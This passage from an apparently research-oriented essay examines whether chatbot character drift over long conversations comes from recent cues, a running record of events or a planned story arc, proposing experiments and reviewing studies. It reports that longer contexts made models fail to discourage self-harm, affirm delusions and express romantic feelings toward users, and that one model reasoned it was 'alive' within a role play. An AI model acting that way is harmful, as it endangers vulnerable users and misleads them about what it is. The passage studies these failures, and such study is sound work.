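This is the most direct evidence against the whole-arc version, but it is far from conclusive. A model could represent an ending that three broad types of event don't capture, or represent it in a way that simple classifiers can't detect. The four models are also much smaller than the leading ones, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with size. Models that reason before they answer can also write out a plan, which these tests wouldn't measure.

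### Experiments that would separate the three versions

The clearest test would keep Marta's last nine turns unchanged, change turns 1 to 50, and regenerate turn 60 many times. The predictions in the table are inferences from the definitions of the three versions and don't appear in the main texts behind story-arc accounts.

| Change to turns 1 to 50 | Recent cues | Running record | Whole arc |
|---|---|---|---|
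| Unrelated text of the same length replaces them | Still cheerful | No complaint | No confrontation |
| The same events happen in a different order | Still cheerful | Similar complaint | Confrontation less likely |
| A summary says only how things now stand | Still cheerful | Similar complaint | Confrontation less likely |
| A summary tells the events in order | Still cheerful | Similar complaint | Confrontation about as likely |

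If the assistant has one stable character, it should remain courteous whatever happens to the early turns. Comparing the two summaries would be especially useful, because only the whole-arc version of the account predicts a difference between them. One summary could say that Marta owes the chatbot thanks and that it feels badly treated, while the other tells how this came about. Neither would contain the chatbot's cool replies, so if it still complained after the change, it couldn't be imitating them.

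If a confrontation followed one summary 20% of the time and the other 10%, the experiment would need about 200 replies to each summary to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The replies would also have to come from many different conversations, since one story might be unusual.

No published study appears to have made all of these changes to conversations with a plot. Several have made one of them.

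#### Adding or removing early turns

Moore and colleagues came closest. Their main test used stretches of up to 20 messages, and they repeated it with earlier messages from the same conversation added at the start. With 350 more messages, models failed to discourage self-harm in 41% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30%. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, and the rate of relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user, by about six. These estimates adjust for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, so simple imitation doesn't seem to explain them.

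The recent-cues version has difficulty explaining this result, but the test did not hold the recent turns completely fixed. In the short version, a model answering the first message in a stretch had no earlier messages, so the added text included the turns just before that message. The test also lacked a comparison with unrelated text of the same length, so part of the effect could come from length alone.

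Qwen3.5-397B's written reasoning suggests that it sometimes treated these conversations as stories. It often justified its replies by describing the conversation as creative writing or role play. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it was "alive" within the narrative. This supports the general idea behind story-arc accounts, but not the claim that the model was heading for a particular ending.

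*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) asked chatbots therapy-style questions about themselves, either in one long conversation or in a new one for each question, and counted recurring themes in their answers. The total was nearly the same either way, but the number of themes rose by 0.044 per question in the long conversation and fell by 0.037 per question across the separate ones. The conversation history seems to have strengthened a self-description that the models already had, which fits a fairly stable character with some drift.

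Earlier dialogue can also change a model's next step without changing the final outcome. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) studied models that kept returning to the same faulty draft. Removing the earlier dialogue, while keeping the current draft and feedback, raised how often a GLM model tried something new from 10% to 67% in a small trial. The model still produced a correct final version no more than 5% of the time.

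#### Changing one reply at a time

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, reused Laban's split requests, keeping the user's messages but replacing the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Replacing every earlier reply fixed 51% of the failed conversations but made 15% of the successful ones fail.

The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the request had lowered the score. On average, 58% of the replacements in a conversation made no difference, 32% raised the score and 11% lowered it. A reply's distance from the end had almost no bearing on its effect. This suggests that particular early replies can matter as much as recent ones. However, the model also rewrote every reply after the replaced one, so an early replacement could have affected the score by changing later replies.

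These were coding, maths and similar tasks, and the scores measured correctness rather than character. So far, only Ding and colleagues have tested how reordering affects a model's manner, and they shuffled coding sessions, which had little plot to disrupt.
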